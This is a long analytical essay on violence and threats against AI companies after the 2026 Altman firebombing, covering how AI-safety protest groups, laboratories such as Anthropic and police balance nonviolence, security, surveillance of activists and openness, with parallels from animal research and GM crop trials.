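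The man was Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's two founders. By the group's account, he had assaulted another member that week for refusing him access to the group's money, and had made statements renouncing nonviolence. Stop AI blocked his access to the funds, told police he might be dangerous and expelled him. When members found his home unlocked and empty on Friday morning, they also contacted the security teams of the large AI companies. No attack followed, and Goldman reported in April 2026 that he was still missing. His intentions remain unknown, so it is unclear whether the warnings prevented an attack.

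Stop AI distanced itself from violence in a way that was unusually damaging to itself. Reporting its own founder tied the group's name to a murder threat in every news story, but staying silent could have led to deaths. Its public statement was less careful. It ended with a message telling Kirchner that members cared about him and that, as far as they knew, he hadn't yet crossed a line he couldn't come back from, followed by the slogan "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win."

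A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to both parts of that message. The objection to the slogan is fair, because hundreds of OpenAI's employees had just spent a day afraid. The reassurance is easier to defend. A man who believes he has already lost everything may be more dangerous than one who thinks he can still come home, and his friends may be the only people he will listen to. They could have reassured him privately and condemned his actions publicly without qualification.

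PauseAI US, the separate American branch of the PauseAI movement, had parted with the two founders of Stop AI before they created that group. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law, for example by chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. Its volunteers must sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. At its protests, organisers turn away signs that could suggest violence, including pictures of blood, and assign somebody to keep the pavement clear. PauseAI US could therefore answer questions about Kirchner by pointing to a rule it had already enforced. It also disclosed that it had held a protest with him in February 2024, which was wise because a journalist would probably have found out.

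The expulsion may also have had a drawback, because Kirchner and his co-founder, Guido Reichstadter, then started their own group, where Elmore had no say over what they did. In Britain, activists frustrated by Earth First!'s commitment to nonviolence had similarly founded the Earth Liberation Front in 1992. A group that expels its most impatient members should expect some of them to organise elsewhere. But neither case proves that strict rules cause violence, because people who leave over such rules may already have been moving towards more extreme tactics.

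### PauseAI and the suspect's messages

Five months later PauseAI itself had to explain its connection with Moreno-Gama, who was accused of attempted murder. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the firebombing and described the 34 messages he had posted on its Discord server. Moderators had judged one message ambiguous and warned him, though PauseAI said none contained an explicit call to violence. He had attended no events and joined no campaigns. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator then began deleting his messages, as the group normally did after a ban, but stopped when others realised investigators might need them.

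PauseAI disclosed the warning and the deletions even though critics could use both against it, which made the rest of its account more believable. The deletions also exposed a weakness in its procedures. Removing a banned user's posts is sensible when the user sends spam, but after a violent crime it can destroy evidence and look like a cover-up.

It is harder to say whether the moderators should have done more about the ambiguous message. Goldman quotes a post by Moreno-Gama from December 2025, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", but PauseAI has not said whether this was the one its moderators flagged. Campaigners often write such sentences to call for peaceful action, such as a petition. If every group reported them, the police would receive even more useless tips, and members might stop discussing their fears where a moderator could see them.

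Stop AI's forum had given a clearer answer when Moreno-Gama introduced himself there and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Somebody told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. The rule kept violent talk off the forum, but the group lost track of a man whose first question had been about violence. A moderator could have enforced the rule and also asked him privately why he wanted to know. Asking might not have changed anything, but it would have given the group more information for deciding whether to warn somebody.

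PauseAI argues that movements like it make violence less likely by giving frightened people a peaceful way to act. Without them, it says, there would be "isolated, desperate individuals" with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, made the same case to Goldman. Moreno-Gama had been on PauseAI's server for about two years, so access to a peaceful movement was not enough to stop the attack he is accused of. But he had apparently never taken part in its campaigns, so his case is a weak test of the theory. A better test would compare, over time, people who join protests with equally frightened people who don't, though violence is so rare that even a large study would have to measure attitudes instead.

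### Wrong or merely ineffective

Other people who warn about extinction argued publicly against violence after the firebombing. The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026) reports that David Krueger, an AI researcher, expected terrorism to discredit the movement and give governments a reason to crack down on dissent. He also feared that governments would start treating AI as a security matter, which would make public oversight and international cooperation harder.

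Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, argued that people who kill for a cause make leaders who support that cause feel like "cowards caving to terrorists". Those leaders would seem to be rewarding violence. The argument is especially strong for people who want an international treaty on AI, because they need support from the leaders of several rival countries, each of whom answers to voters.

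Critics found such arguments inadequate. A commentator who posts as XLR8Harder pointed out that believing violence is ineffective is different from not wanting it. Sriram Krishnan, quoted in The Verge, told "doomers" not to rely on having said that violence is "not the rational response". Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, compared some condemnations to the disclaimer "this is not financial advice".

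The complaint that moderates reject violence on strategic rather than moral grounds is partly unfair as a description of what they said. On the day of the firebombing, the head of the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible", without mentioning strategy. Agustín Covarrubias said in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer that violence is wrong whatever cause it serves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence would be immoral even if it worked. He thinks people dwell on its ineffectiveness because that is the less obvious point, and that critics who demand exactly the right wording are setting an impossible standard.

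There is more historical evidence for the complaint than the critics offered. Violence sometimes works, as it very probably did at Lemóniz. Activists also renounced tree-spiking largely for strategic reasons, and Roselle abandoned that renunciation when he lost faith in the alternatives.

A moral rule against violence has a different weakness. Someone who believes that everyone is about to die may think the rule no longer applies. Soares addressed this with a strategic argument, saying that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." The Humane Society had made both the moral and the strategic argument in 2008, with the moral one first.

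### When campaigns keep failing

If despair leads people towards radical tactics, moderates might reduce the danger by changing how supporters experience defeat. Thomas, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation*, explored this with a computer simulation of 1,000 protesters. Each has four scores from 0 to 100. D measures how far the person has drifted from the movement, I the willingness to change tactics, M moral conviction and E energy. All of them begin by protesting conventionally. In each round, an authority announces that the protest has succeeded or failed, and the scores change by amounts based on nine experiments with 1,663 participants. A person stays at home in the next round if

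D > (I + M + E) / 3

and switches between conventional and radical tactics if

I > (M + E) / 2

Protesters can also dispute a failure. They may decide that a lost vote still built a movement, for example, or their friends may persuade them that it did. In the model, someone reinterprets a failure alone when

Z × (100 − D) / 100 > F

where Z is a random number between 0 and 1, and F is a threshold that represents how hard it is to see any success in the result. If F is 0.2, a fully committed person (D = 0) manages this 80 percent of the time and a half-committed one (D = 50) 60 percent. If F is 0.8, the fully committed person manages it only 20 percent of the time, and the half-committed one never does.

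When the authority announced failure in only 20 percent of rounds and people could easily reinterpret the failure, the movement remained mostly conventional. When failure came in 80 percent of rounds and was hard to dispute, 79 percent of the population ended up as "latent radicals", who had stopped protesting but would choose radical tactics if they started again. Another 14 percent were still protesting conventionally. Active radicals never exceeded 4 percent as the researchers varied how often failure came and how hard it was to dispute.

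This falls far short of predicting a firebombing. Thomas and colleagues count civil disobedience as radical, so a latent radical may be ready only to sit in a road. The simulated authority can only announce success or failure and never adapts to the protesters. The model also leaves out opposing movements and the sudden events that might bring inactive people back. Its psychological estimates come from experiments in which people imagined having taken part in a protest, and small errors in those estimates could build up over 10,000 rounds.

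The simulation fits the early history of SHAC, when success made militants less violent. It also suggests that moderates should tell supporters about partial victories, such as a delayed data centre or a new testing requirement. The victories have to be real, because supporters who catch their leaders exaggerating may stop believing them. Contact also matters, because a simulated person with no contacts can't hear from anyone who sees the result differently. The researchers did not simulate expulsions, but in their model an expelled member who lost all contact with the movement would have one less protection against despair.

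### Whom to march with

People who want AI slowed or regulated disagree about how broad their movement should be. Researchers and policy specialists have mostly worked through private meetings and expert advice. Protest groups want to mobilise the public, and opponents of data centres have local grievances. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, warns in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a popular campaign would risk linking respectable organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". He also thinks a coalition built around everyone's grievances could drop the risk of extinction, the issue that brought many of the experts into the field.

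Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, replies in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that the AI safety movement will never match the industry's money and influence without allies. A March 2026 protest in San Francisco, "Stop the AI Race", drew at most a couple of hundred people, which lends his argument some support. Leicht's worry about association is also reasonable, but staying apart might not help much, because Krishnan and others blamed "doomers" in general without checking which groups had protested together.

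Appearing at the same event can obscure distinctions that organisations have worked hard to establish. In November 2025 PauseAI US said that it did not work with Stop AI. The following March, Elmore spoke at the San Francisco protest, in which Stop AI also took part. Attending the same march doesn't mean that two groups are working together, but a newspaper reader couldn't tell that from a photograph of the crowd. Organisers can reduce the confusion by publishing an event's rules and sponsors beforehand.

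A broad coalition also has to explain its rules to newcomers. Transformer describes strangers on Instagram and Reddit joking approvingly about the firebomb while people in AI safety condemned it. A larger movement would recruit from a public that includes some of those strangers. An alliance would also be risky for data-centre opponents, since reporters could question them about Moreno-Gama and question PauseAI about the shooting in Indianapolis.

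The most useful requirement for partners is a commitment about conduct. PauseAI US welcomes people with any concern about AI but expects them to support its proposed solutions, which would exclude a resident who just wants a quieter neighbourhood. In a joint campaign on a single bill, partners could keep their own aims and agree only to reject violence, threats and sabotage, and to report credible threats. Each group could then leave after the vote, which would ease Leicht's fear that the subject of extinction would be lost in a permanent alliance.

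The agreement between partners should also cover language. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, just over two weeks after hiring him, when recordings emerged of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would want the industry shut down. He still campaigns, and now argues for the broadest possible coalition. Partners who accept his retraction can reasonably ask him not to use similar language again.

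Whether to exclude groups like Stop AI, which break the law without violence, is harder to decide. Insiders who need access to ministers may have to keep away from blockades, and a lawful group can't let others break the law at its own events. But nonviolent disruption can draw attention to a subject in ways that help moderates, as it may have helped Friends of the Earth after the M25 protests. Excluding these groups also cuts off contact with people who may be the first to notice that a member has become dangerous. Stop AI's own members warned the police about Kirchner.

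Insiders at AI companies can help moderates by refusing to treat all critics alike. After OpenAI's Chris Lehane spoke of irresponsible criticism, Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at the company, publicly objected to lumping AI's critics together as "doomers". Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly of the anti-AI movement* reports that Wolfe later read Lehane's full remarks and viewed them more favorably. His original point still mattered, because people who distrust PauseAI may believe an OpenAI employee who says the group's concerns are legitimate.

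Bari's coalition offers a precedent for rejecting sabotage without rejecting all lawbreaking. In the summer after the renunciation, she and her allies organised months of protests against logging in the redwood forests. Participants could block roads and risk arrest, but they could not damage logging equipment. This rule was too timid for some environmentalists and would have been too radical for a strictly lawful organisation. But it allowed people who disagreed about breaking the law to campaign beside timber workers, who had good reason to fear spiked logs.

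## Security and openness at attacked laboratories

Moderate groups can set rules for their own members, but a laboratory's managers decide how much to tell these groups and whether to meet them. After an attack, managers have good reason to tell outsiders less. Suppose that after the fire at the invented laboratory, the residents' association asks for its accident records and the company refuses, saying that an arsonist might use them. The association relies on rumours instead and publishes an incorrect figure. The company calls the association ill-informed, and the council stops inviting it to meetings. The fire has damaged the association's standing by making the company more secretive, even though nobody's opinion of arson has changed.

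Attacked laboratories are justified in keeping some information secret, such as floor plans, which would help an arsonist but be of little use to residents judging safety. Residents could learn a good deal about safety from the number of accidents, which would hardly help an arsonist. Most disputes over openness concern information between these two extremes.

### Confidentiality in British animal research

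British animal research was secretive well before SHAC's campaign. Section 24 of the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 made it a crime for officials to disclose information they had received in confidence while administering the act, except as part of their duties. The maximum sentence was two years in prison. The section protected commercial secrets and unpublished ideas as well as people. In 2002, a House of Lords committee recommended repealing the section, but the government kept it.

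When the Freedom of Information Act took effect in 2005, the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection (BUAV), a lawful campaign group, asked the Home Office for more detail about five licensed projects. It did not ask for the names of researchers or institutions. A tribunal sided with BUAV, but in 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled for the Home Office. The Freedom of Information Act exempts information that another law forbids officials to release, and section 24 of the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 barred them from disclosing what scientists had supplied in confidence. The case therefore depended on whether the scientists had expected confidentiality when they applied, and the Home Office did not have to show that disclosure would put anyone in danger.

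BUAV had more success when it asked Newcastle University for licences covering experiments on monkeys. The university objected partly on the grounds that disclosure could endanger its staff. In 2011 a tribunal ordered the university to release most of the information. The researchers had already published papers about the work under their own names, so a violent activist would have learned little from the licences about whom to attack.

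European law offered a way to tell the public about animal research without identifying the researchers. The EU's 2010 directive on animal research requires applicants to write a summary of their project for the general public, giving its aims, the number and kinds of animals, the harm they are likely to suffer, and the steps taken to replace, reduce or refine their use. The summary must leave out the names and addresses of the institution and its staff. Britain began publishing summaries under these rules in 2013 and continued after leaving the EU.

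A welfare charity can use the Home Office's summaries of licensed experiments to find out how often scientists propose a painful procedure and whether they considered an alternative. But the Home Office publishes each summary only after granting the licence, so the charity cannot object before the experiment is approved. Secrecy about the full applications still causes litigation, including a case in which BUAV's successor, Cruelty Free International, won a ruling in August 2026.

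### Pro-Test and the Concordat

In early 2006, while the University of Oxford was still trying to finish its animal laboratory, 16-year-old Laurie Pycroft founded Pro-Test to defend the project. Several hundred people joined its first march through Oxford that February. Universities had usually advised their scientists to keep quiet, but some scientists explained their work publicly at the march, under their own names. Speakers included Tipu Aziz, a neurosurgeon who had experimented on monkeys to develop treatments for Parkinson's disease.

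The Pro-Test march added a second group of named people to a dispute that the public had mostly known through anonymous threats and unnamed researchers. It did less for moderate reformers, because Pro-Test wanted to win support for animal research. Someone who thought Oxford should build the laboratory but use fewer monkeys had no obvious place among either the marchers or their opponents.

Institutions took longer to change. In October 2012, after a poll found that acceptance of animal research had fallen, about 40 organisations promised to be more open. Understanding Animal Research, which advocates for such work, then drew up the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research in the UK. It began in May 2014 with 72 signatories, including universities, companies, charities and funders.

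Signatories committed to be clear about when, how and why they used animals, communicate better with the media and the public, give people opportunities to find out about the research, and report each year on their progress. The first commitment covered the harms and limitations of the research as well as its benefits. Each signatory had to put a statement about its use of animals on its website and be ready to answer questions. No signatory had to name researchers or publish anything that would endanger them.

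Understanding Animal Research compiles its annual reports on the Concordat largely from the signatories' own answers. According to these reports, nearly all signatories soon had statements on their websites, and more institutions published animal numbers, photographs and films. More than 120 organisations had signed by the tenth anniversary, and research bodies in several other countries had adopted similar agreements.

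Public opinion hardly changed. In Ipsos MORI surveys from 2014, 2016 and 2018, about two-thirds of British adults said they could accept animal research for medical purposes if there was no alternative. In 2018, more than a third still chose "secretive" to describe the organisations that carry it out. The Concordat may have prevented a further fall in support, but there is no comparable country without an agreement to test this against. It did not cause most of the decline in violence, which came several years earlier. That decline probably made the Concordat possible, because managers were more willing to publish photographs when they no longer expected firebombs.

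Critics argue that this kind of openness is selective, because the institution decides what to show and is unlikely to publicise its own failings. A university can film healthy mice in clean cages and leave out the animals that died when an experiment went wrong. The agreement is voluntary and has no independent inspector. In 2013 BUAV published the results of an undercover investigation at Imperial College London, alleging that staff had neglected animals and broken licence conditions. An inquiry commissioned by the college found that its system for overseeing animal research needed substantial improvement.

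The sociologists Carmen McLeod and Pru Hobson-West compared documents from animal protection groups, researchers and government, and found that all of them favoured transparency but expected different things from it. Researchers mostly hoped that informing people better would earn their trust, while critics hoped it would lead people to demand change. Selective openness can still help the critics, because a charity can ask specific questions about a published number, and a university that has promised to answer questions finds it harder to dismiss the charity as a security risk.

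### The location of a field trial

GM field trials pose a harder problem because neighbours need to know the location, which is also the most dangerous detail to publish. Organic farmers need to know whether pollen might reach their crops, and beekeepers need to know where not to put their hives. Britain published map references for its farm-scale trials, and saboteurs also used them to find the sites. Some scientists asked for secret sites after vandals destroyed a potato trial at the University of Leeds in 2008.

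In 2004, Pierre Azelvandre, who lived in Alsace, asked the mayor of Sausheim for the records of GM trials in the commune, including the sheets that identified the plots. He received only some of the records and went to court. France's highest administrative court eventually asked the European Court of Justice how much the authorities had to disclose.

The European court ruled in February 2009 that the location of a GM release can never be confidential. The EU's 2001 directive on GM organisms lets companies keep some commercial information secret, but expressly excludes the location. The public may know the location as precisely as the company must report it to the authorities for the environmental risk assessment, down to the individual plot if the assessment uses it. France had good evidence for its argument that disclosure could threaten public order, because reapers had been destroying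 about half of its trials each summer. The court answered that fear of domestic unrest does not excuse a government from applying EU law.

Scientists fairly complained that the ruling gave neighbours the right to know where trials were held but left researchers to pay for security, which at Rothamsted cost three times as much as the science. Researchers who could not afford that might abandon their trials, and then nobody would learn whether the crops were safe. Switzerland responded by funding a protected site where public researchers have grown GM plants since 2014. The state pays to guard the site, and its location is public, so neighbours keep their right to know. This arrangement only suits a country where a few small trials can share one site.

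The principle applies more easily to data centres than to field trials. Owners cannot hide data centres, and the information people nearby want about water, power and noise would be of little use to an attacker. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies violent extremism at the Royal Military College of Canada, said at an event covered by The National that pausing construction while officials publish water and environmental studies "helps to narrow the accountability gap".

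### Threats and guards at AI companies

Anthropic spent $2,745,874 on security for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in 2025, more than four times his salary. It spent another $1,293,629 on his sister Daniela, the company's president. The figures come from the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, which Dina (2026) checked for *Dario Amodei's 80% pledge is 'voluntary, revocable', Anthropic says*. A security firm had studied the risks to both, and the board concluded that the concerns were genuine and related to their work.

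Lin (2026) reports in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* that Anthropic has had round-the-clock security since 2024. The 2025 spending came before the April 2026 firebomb at Sam Altman's home, so that attack cannot explain it. Anthropic did not disclose its 2024 security costs, so outsiders cannot tell how fast they have grown. Meta spent far more on Mark Zuckerberg's security, about $22.5 million in 2025 before air travel.

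For an AI company these are small sums. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. Security for both siblings, including $97,055 for Dario Amodei's flights, came to about $4.1 million, or

4.1 million / 131 billion ≈ 0.003 percent

of that. Sabotage could make a GM trial too expensive to run, but threats against executives will not make AI too expensive to build. They are much more likely to affect how the company treats people who come to its door or write to it.

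Several threats against Anthropic became public in 2026. According to Lin, a man who had applied for a job under a false identity allegedly threatened employees' children in April because he thought the company had stolen his work. In June a customer who wanted a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. In August a user told Claude, the company's chatbot, that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights", but he later told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking.

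Another incident shows how easily an ambiguous act can be reported as a threat. On 15 April, five days after the firebombing, a man got into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed". Lin lists this among the threats. The opening of the Wall Street Journal's investigation, republished in The Currency's *The AI backlash has tech executives fearing for their lives*, adds that he said he needed to warn someone. He may have been threatening the executive, trying to save him, or confused. The guard had to take him seriously in any case, but without further evidence he should not be counted as a violent opponent of AI.

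None of these four people is known to have belonged to a campaign group. Two had a personal grievance against the company, one said he was joking and one said he had come to warn somebody. Most of the trouble Anthropic has publicly faced therefore looks like what any famous company attracts, and closer surveillance of protest groups would probably not have found these men sooner.

Liferaft, a security intelligence firm, counted a sevenfold rise in online threats against AI executives and data centres between late February and May 2026. The rise is alarming but hard to interpret, because the firebombing happened in the middle of that period and set off a great deal of violent talk, much of it from people who would never act on it. Liferaft also sells threat monitoring, which was in strong demand, and Rosenberg's *Silicon Valley Embraces New Breed of Bodyguards After Altman Attack, AI Backlash*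 describes booming business for security firms.

Some of the danger was real. The National reports that American prosecutors named opposition to data centres as one motive for a foiled plot to attack a martial arts event at the White House in June. The plot could have been far deadlier than the few other cases of violence connected with AI, although its target was not an AI company and its alleged motives were mixed.

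### Anthropic's monitoring of activists

In September 2026 The American Prospect published an investigation by Boguslaw, who argued from job postings and interviews that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists opposed to rapid AI development. An August posting sought a specialist to "identify, assess, track, and investigate global threats", and listed activism among those threats, alongside terrorism and crime. In a 2025 podcast, one of the company's security managers described getting an hour's warning that a protest in another city would start early, which allowed an executive to avoid it.

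Boguslaw also calls the approach "pre-crime", a science-fiction term for punishing people before they have done anything. The term is the reporter's, while an Anthropic manager spoke in the podcast of moving from "reactive information" to "predictive and preventative" threat management, which could mean anything from reading public announcements to keeping files on individuals.

Anthropic did not answer Boguslaw's request for comment. *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* (Ulaş, 2026), an article on a Turkish culture site, summarises the company's position as a denial. The company had been more specific in July, when it told The Wall Street Journal, "We track concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process". The Journal found that Anthropic's security staff had already been following several of the people the company reported to police.

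There is firm evidence that Anthropic follows protests that might affect its staff and keeps records on some individuals whose behaviour worries it. Nothing published shows that it keeps records on people merely because they campaign against AI, though the job posting gives campaigners a reason to ask. Knowing when a march will block a street is also very different from identifying the marchers. The protest in the podcast had a permit, so its organisers had already told the city when and where it would take place.

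Anthropic told San Francisco police that the man with the alleged rifle "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026), but did not hand over the chats. Boguslaw notes that the company cited its own policy. Requiring the police to obtain a court order protects users' privacy, and most users would want such a rule. But here the police received the accusation without the messages, which also contained the man's best defence, that he was obviously joking. If a company thinks a threat is serious enough to report, it should normally be willing to show the police what was written.

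Companies have a strong incentive to report too much, because they are more likely to be sued over a murder they could have prevented than over a police visit to an angry customer. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the Standard that companies face significant liability if they stay silent and a crime follows. He said that as they become more hated, there is "more pressure on them to over-disclose", even though they know some of the people they name should not be targets.

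### Official bulletins and ordinary protest

Police decide what to look for partly from threat bulletins circulated by government agencies. In July 2025 WIRED reported that some Department of Homeland Security bulletins about protests against immigration raids treated common behaviour, such as riding a bicycle near a protest or livestreaming the police, as a possible sign of violent tactics. The same method would be easy to apply to AI. A bulletin on threats to data centres might tell officers to watch for people who photograph the site, ask about its power supply or attend several council meetings, but most people who do all three are residents preparing an objection.

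Agencies reply that an attacker's preparations can look like the listed indicators, that one indicator proves nothing, and that their bulletins usually remind officers that peaceful protest is protected. This defense would be stronger if officers read the reminder as carefully as the list. Someone stopped for taking a photograph may not come to the next meeting, even if the bulletin included the reminder.

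Boguslaw expects such confusion to grow if the federal government designates AI as critical infrastructure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has asked for that designation. Boguslaw describes the group as one of AI's boosters, but it also campaigns for safety rules, so at least some moderates believe stronger protection serves their aims. The designation would not itself make protest a crime. But many American states have raised the penalties for trespassing at pipelines and similar sites, and a legislature could extend them to data centres, much as British ministers added animal laboratories to their list of protected sites in 2026.

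At the event reported by The National, Veilleux-Lepage and Lubrano, both scholars of extremism, warned officials and companies against equating organised opposition to data centres, or calls for regulation, with anti-technology extremism. Veilleux-Lepage complained that technology executives too often treat regulation as a concession to extremists. If that attitude spread, moderates would not get the reforms they asked for, because every request would look like a demand backed by violence.

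### Attacks, theft and misuse by insiders

Anthropic wrote in its filing that public attention "has increased physical and informational security risks", and mentioned threats to employees and attempts to obtain confidential information in the same sentence. Investors may not need to distinguish between the two kinds of risk, but moderates do, because a laboratory can apply a measure to them that is reasonable against one danger while citing the other as the reason.

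AI companies face at least three dangers. Someone with no use for a company's models may attack its staff or buildings. A foreign government or a criminal may try to steal a model unnoticed, chiefly by copying its weights. These are the numbers produced by training, and anyone with enough computers could use them to run the model. An employee with legitimate access may also misuse a model or secretly change it.

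| Measure | Danger it mainly addresses | Who else bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and visitor checks | Attacks | Journalists and protesters, slightly |
| Leaving staff's personal details out of public documents | Attacks | Few people, if the documents still describe the work |
| Recording who attends protests | Attacks, in rare cases | Peaceful protesters |
| Tight limits on access to model weights | Theft and insider misuse | Outside evaluators who need deep access |
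| Logs of what staff do with models | Insider misuse and theft | Whistleblowers, if managers use the logs to find them |
| Broad confidentiality agreements | Theft of secrets | Whistleblowers, journalists and evaluators |

Moderates depend on outside evaluators to test whether a company's safety claims are true. Amodei has proposed placing such evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as accepting this even if its competitors do not. These evaluators need access to unreleased models, so a laboratory can reasonably check whether they might steal one, but it would be unreasonable to reject them for having once signed a petition for a pause. Screening for theft can easily become screening for political views if the security department does the vetting and its job description lists activism among the threats.

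Evaluators outside the companies have had a related problem for years. Testing whether a model will help with something dangerous means asking it to, which can look exactly like misuse. In March 2024, hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts. Security teams could fairly answer that a criminal would also claim to be a researcher. Registering testers in advance solves part of this problem, but it gives the company a say in who may examine its models.

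Whistleblowers are hard to tell from disloyal insiders, since both take information outside the laboratory. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, alleging that he had leaked information. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers. He also said managers had earlier reprimanded him for warning the board that the company's security against theft was too weak. If his account is right, the company used its secrecy rules against an employee who wanted better security. OpenAI denied that his warning had led to his dismissal.

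California tried to draw this line in a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. The law protects employees who work on severe risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and publish their safety plans. They may redact passages to protect trade secrets, security or the public, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The redacted plans resemble the anonymous summaries of animal experiments. Campaigners can at least see that something is missing and ask an official to look at it.

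### Narrow criteria, published rules and continued contact

British police once applied the undefined label "domestic extremism" to both arsonists and people holding placards. AI companies could avoid doing the same by opening a file on a person only for specific conduct, such as a threat against an identifiable target or an attempt to find out where an employee lives, and not for strong opinions or harsh images. Dellinger (2026), in *Body Bags Found Outside OpenAI HQ*, describes a protest in July at which two groups laid out body bags, with a banner naming children killed when an American bomb hit an Iranian school. People arriving for work might have been frightened, but once guards had read the banner, they could see that the protest was about the company's military work and threatened nobody.

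The security side's best reply is that narrow criteria miss dangerous people. In an invented example, a million people post angrily about AI and ten of them would attack somebody. A broad system flags nine of the ten but also one in every thousand harmless people, or about 1,000, so fewer than 1 percent of those it flags are dangerous. A narrow system flags only six of the ten but just one in 100,000 harmless people, or about ten, so 6 of the 16 it flags (38 percent) are dangerous. A head of security could still argue that missing three more attackers is worse than keeping a thousand unnecessary files.

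That depends on what happens to the thousand people. If an analyst reads a post, finds nothing and deletes the record, little harm is done. If the police visit each of them, as they visited an Oklahoma man who had told Anthropic's customer service chatbot he was coming with his pistol, the harm is much greater, and an overworked team may overlook the nine. A company could reasonably read many posts but keep records and call the police only on narrow grounds.

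Rules on how long to keep files also matter. John Catt, a British peace campaigner in his eighties with no criminal record, discovered that the national database on domestic extremism held police records of his presence at dozens of protests, many of them outside an arms factory where other demonstrators had committed crimes. In 2015 Britain's Supreme Court ruled for the police. The majority thought that the intrusion was minor, because he had protested in public, and that police needed to understand how groups with some violent members were organised. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights disagreed, objecting that the police had no clear definition of domestic extremism and no fixed limit on how long they could keep the information.

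That judgment does not bind an American company, and the First Amendment restrains the government rather than private firms. A company could still publish what conduct leads it to open a file, how long it keeps the file, when it tells the police and how someone can challenge a mistake. Security staff will object that an attacker could study the rules and stay just below the threshold. That is a good reason to keep search terms and methods secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold a time limit or a right of appeal, which don't tell an attacker how to avoid notice. Anthropic says it already has a process for persons of interest, so to publish an outline it would mainly need to decide which of its practices it is prepared to defend publicly.

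Companies should also keep meeting lawful critics after an attack, which they can do without negotiating with the attackers. In February 2010, less than a year after arsonists burned his car, the neuroscientist David Jentsch and his colleague Dario Ringach publicly debated critics of animal research at the University of California, Los Angeles. In Britain, animal welfare specialists stayed on the government's advisory committee throughout the SHAC campaign.

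Meetings with critics give strangers a chance to learn about staff and premises, but a laboratory can hold the meetings elsewhere and send people whose names are already public. A harder problem is that contact with moderates does not control anyone outside their groups. At Colmar, INRA gave critics of GM crops a part in supervising the trial, and saboteurs destroyed the vines anyway. Contact can still bring warnings, however. When Stop AI's members feared that Sam Kirchner had become dangerous, they called the security teams of the companies they had been protesting against. Activists who believe that a company keeps files on them for protesting may hesitate to make that call.
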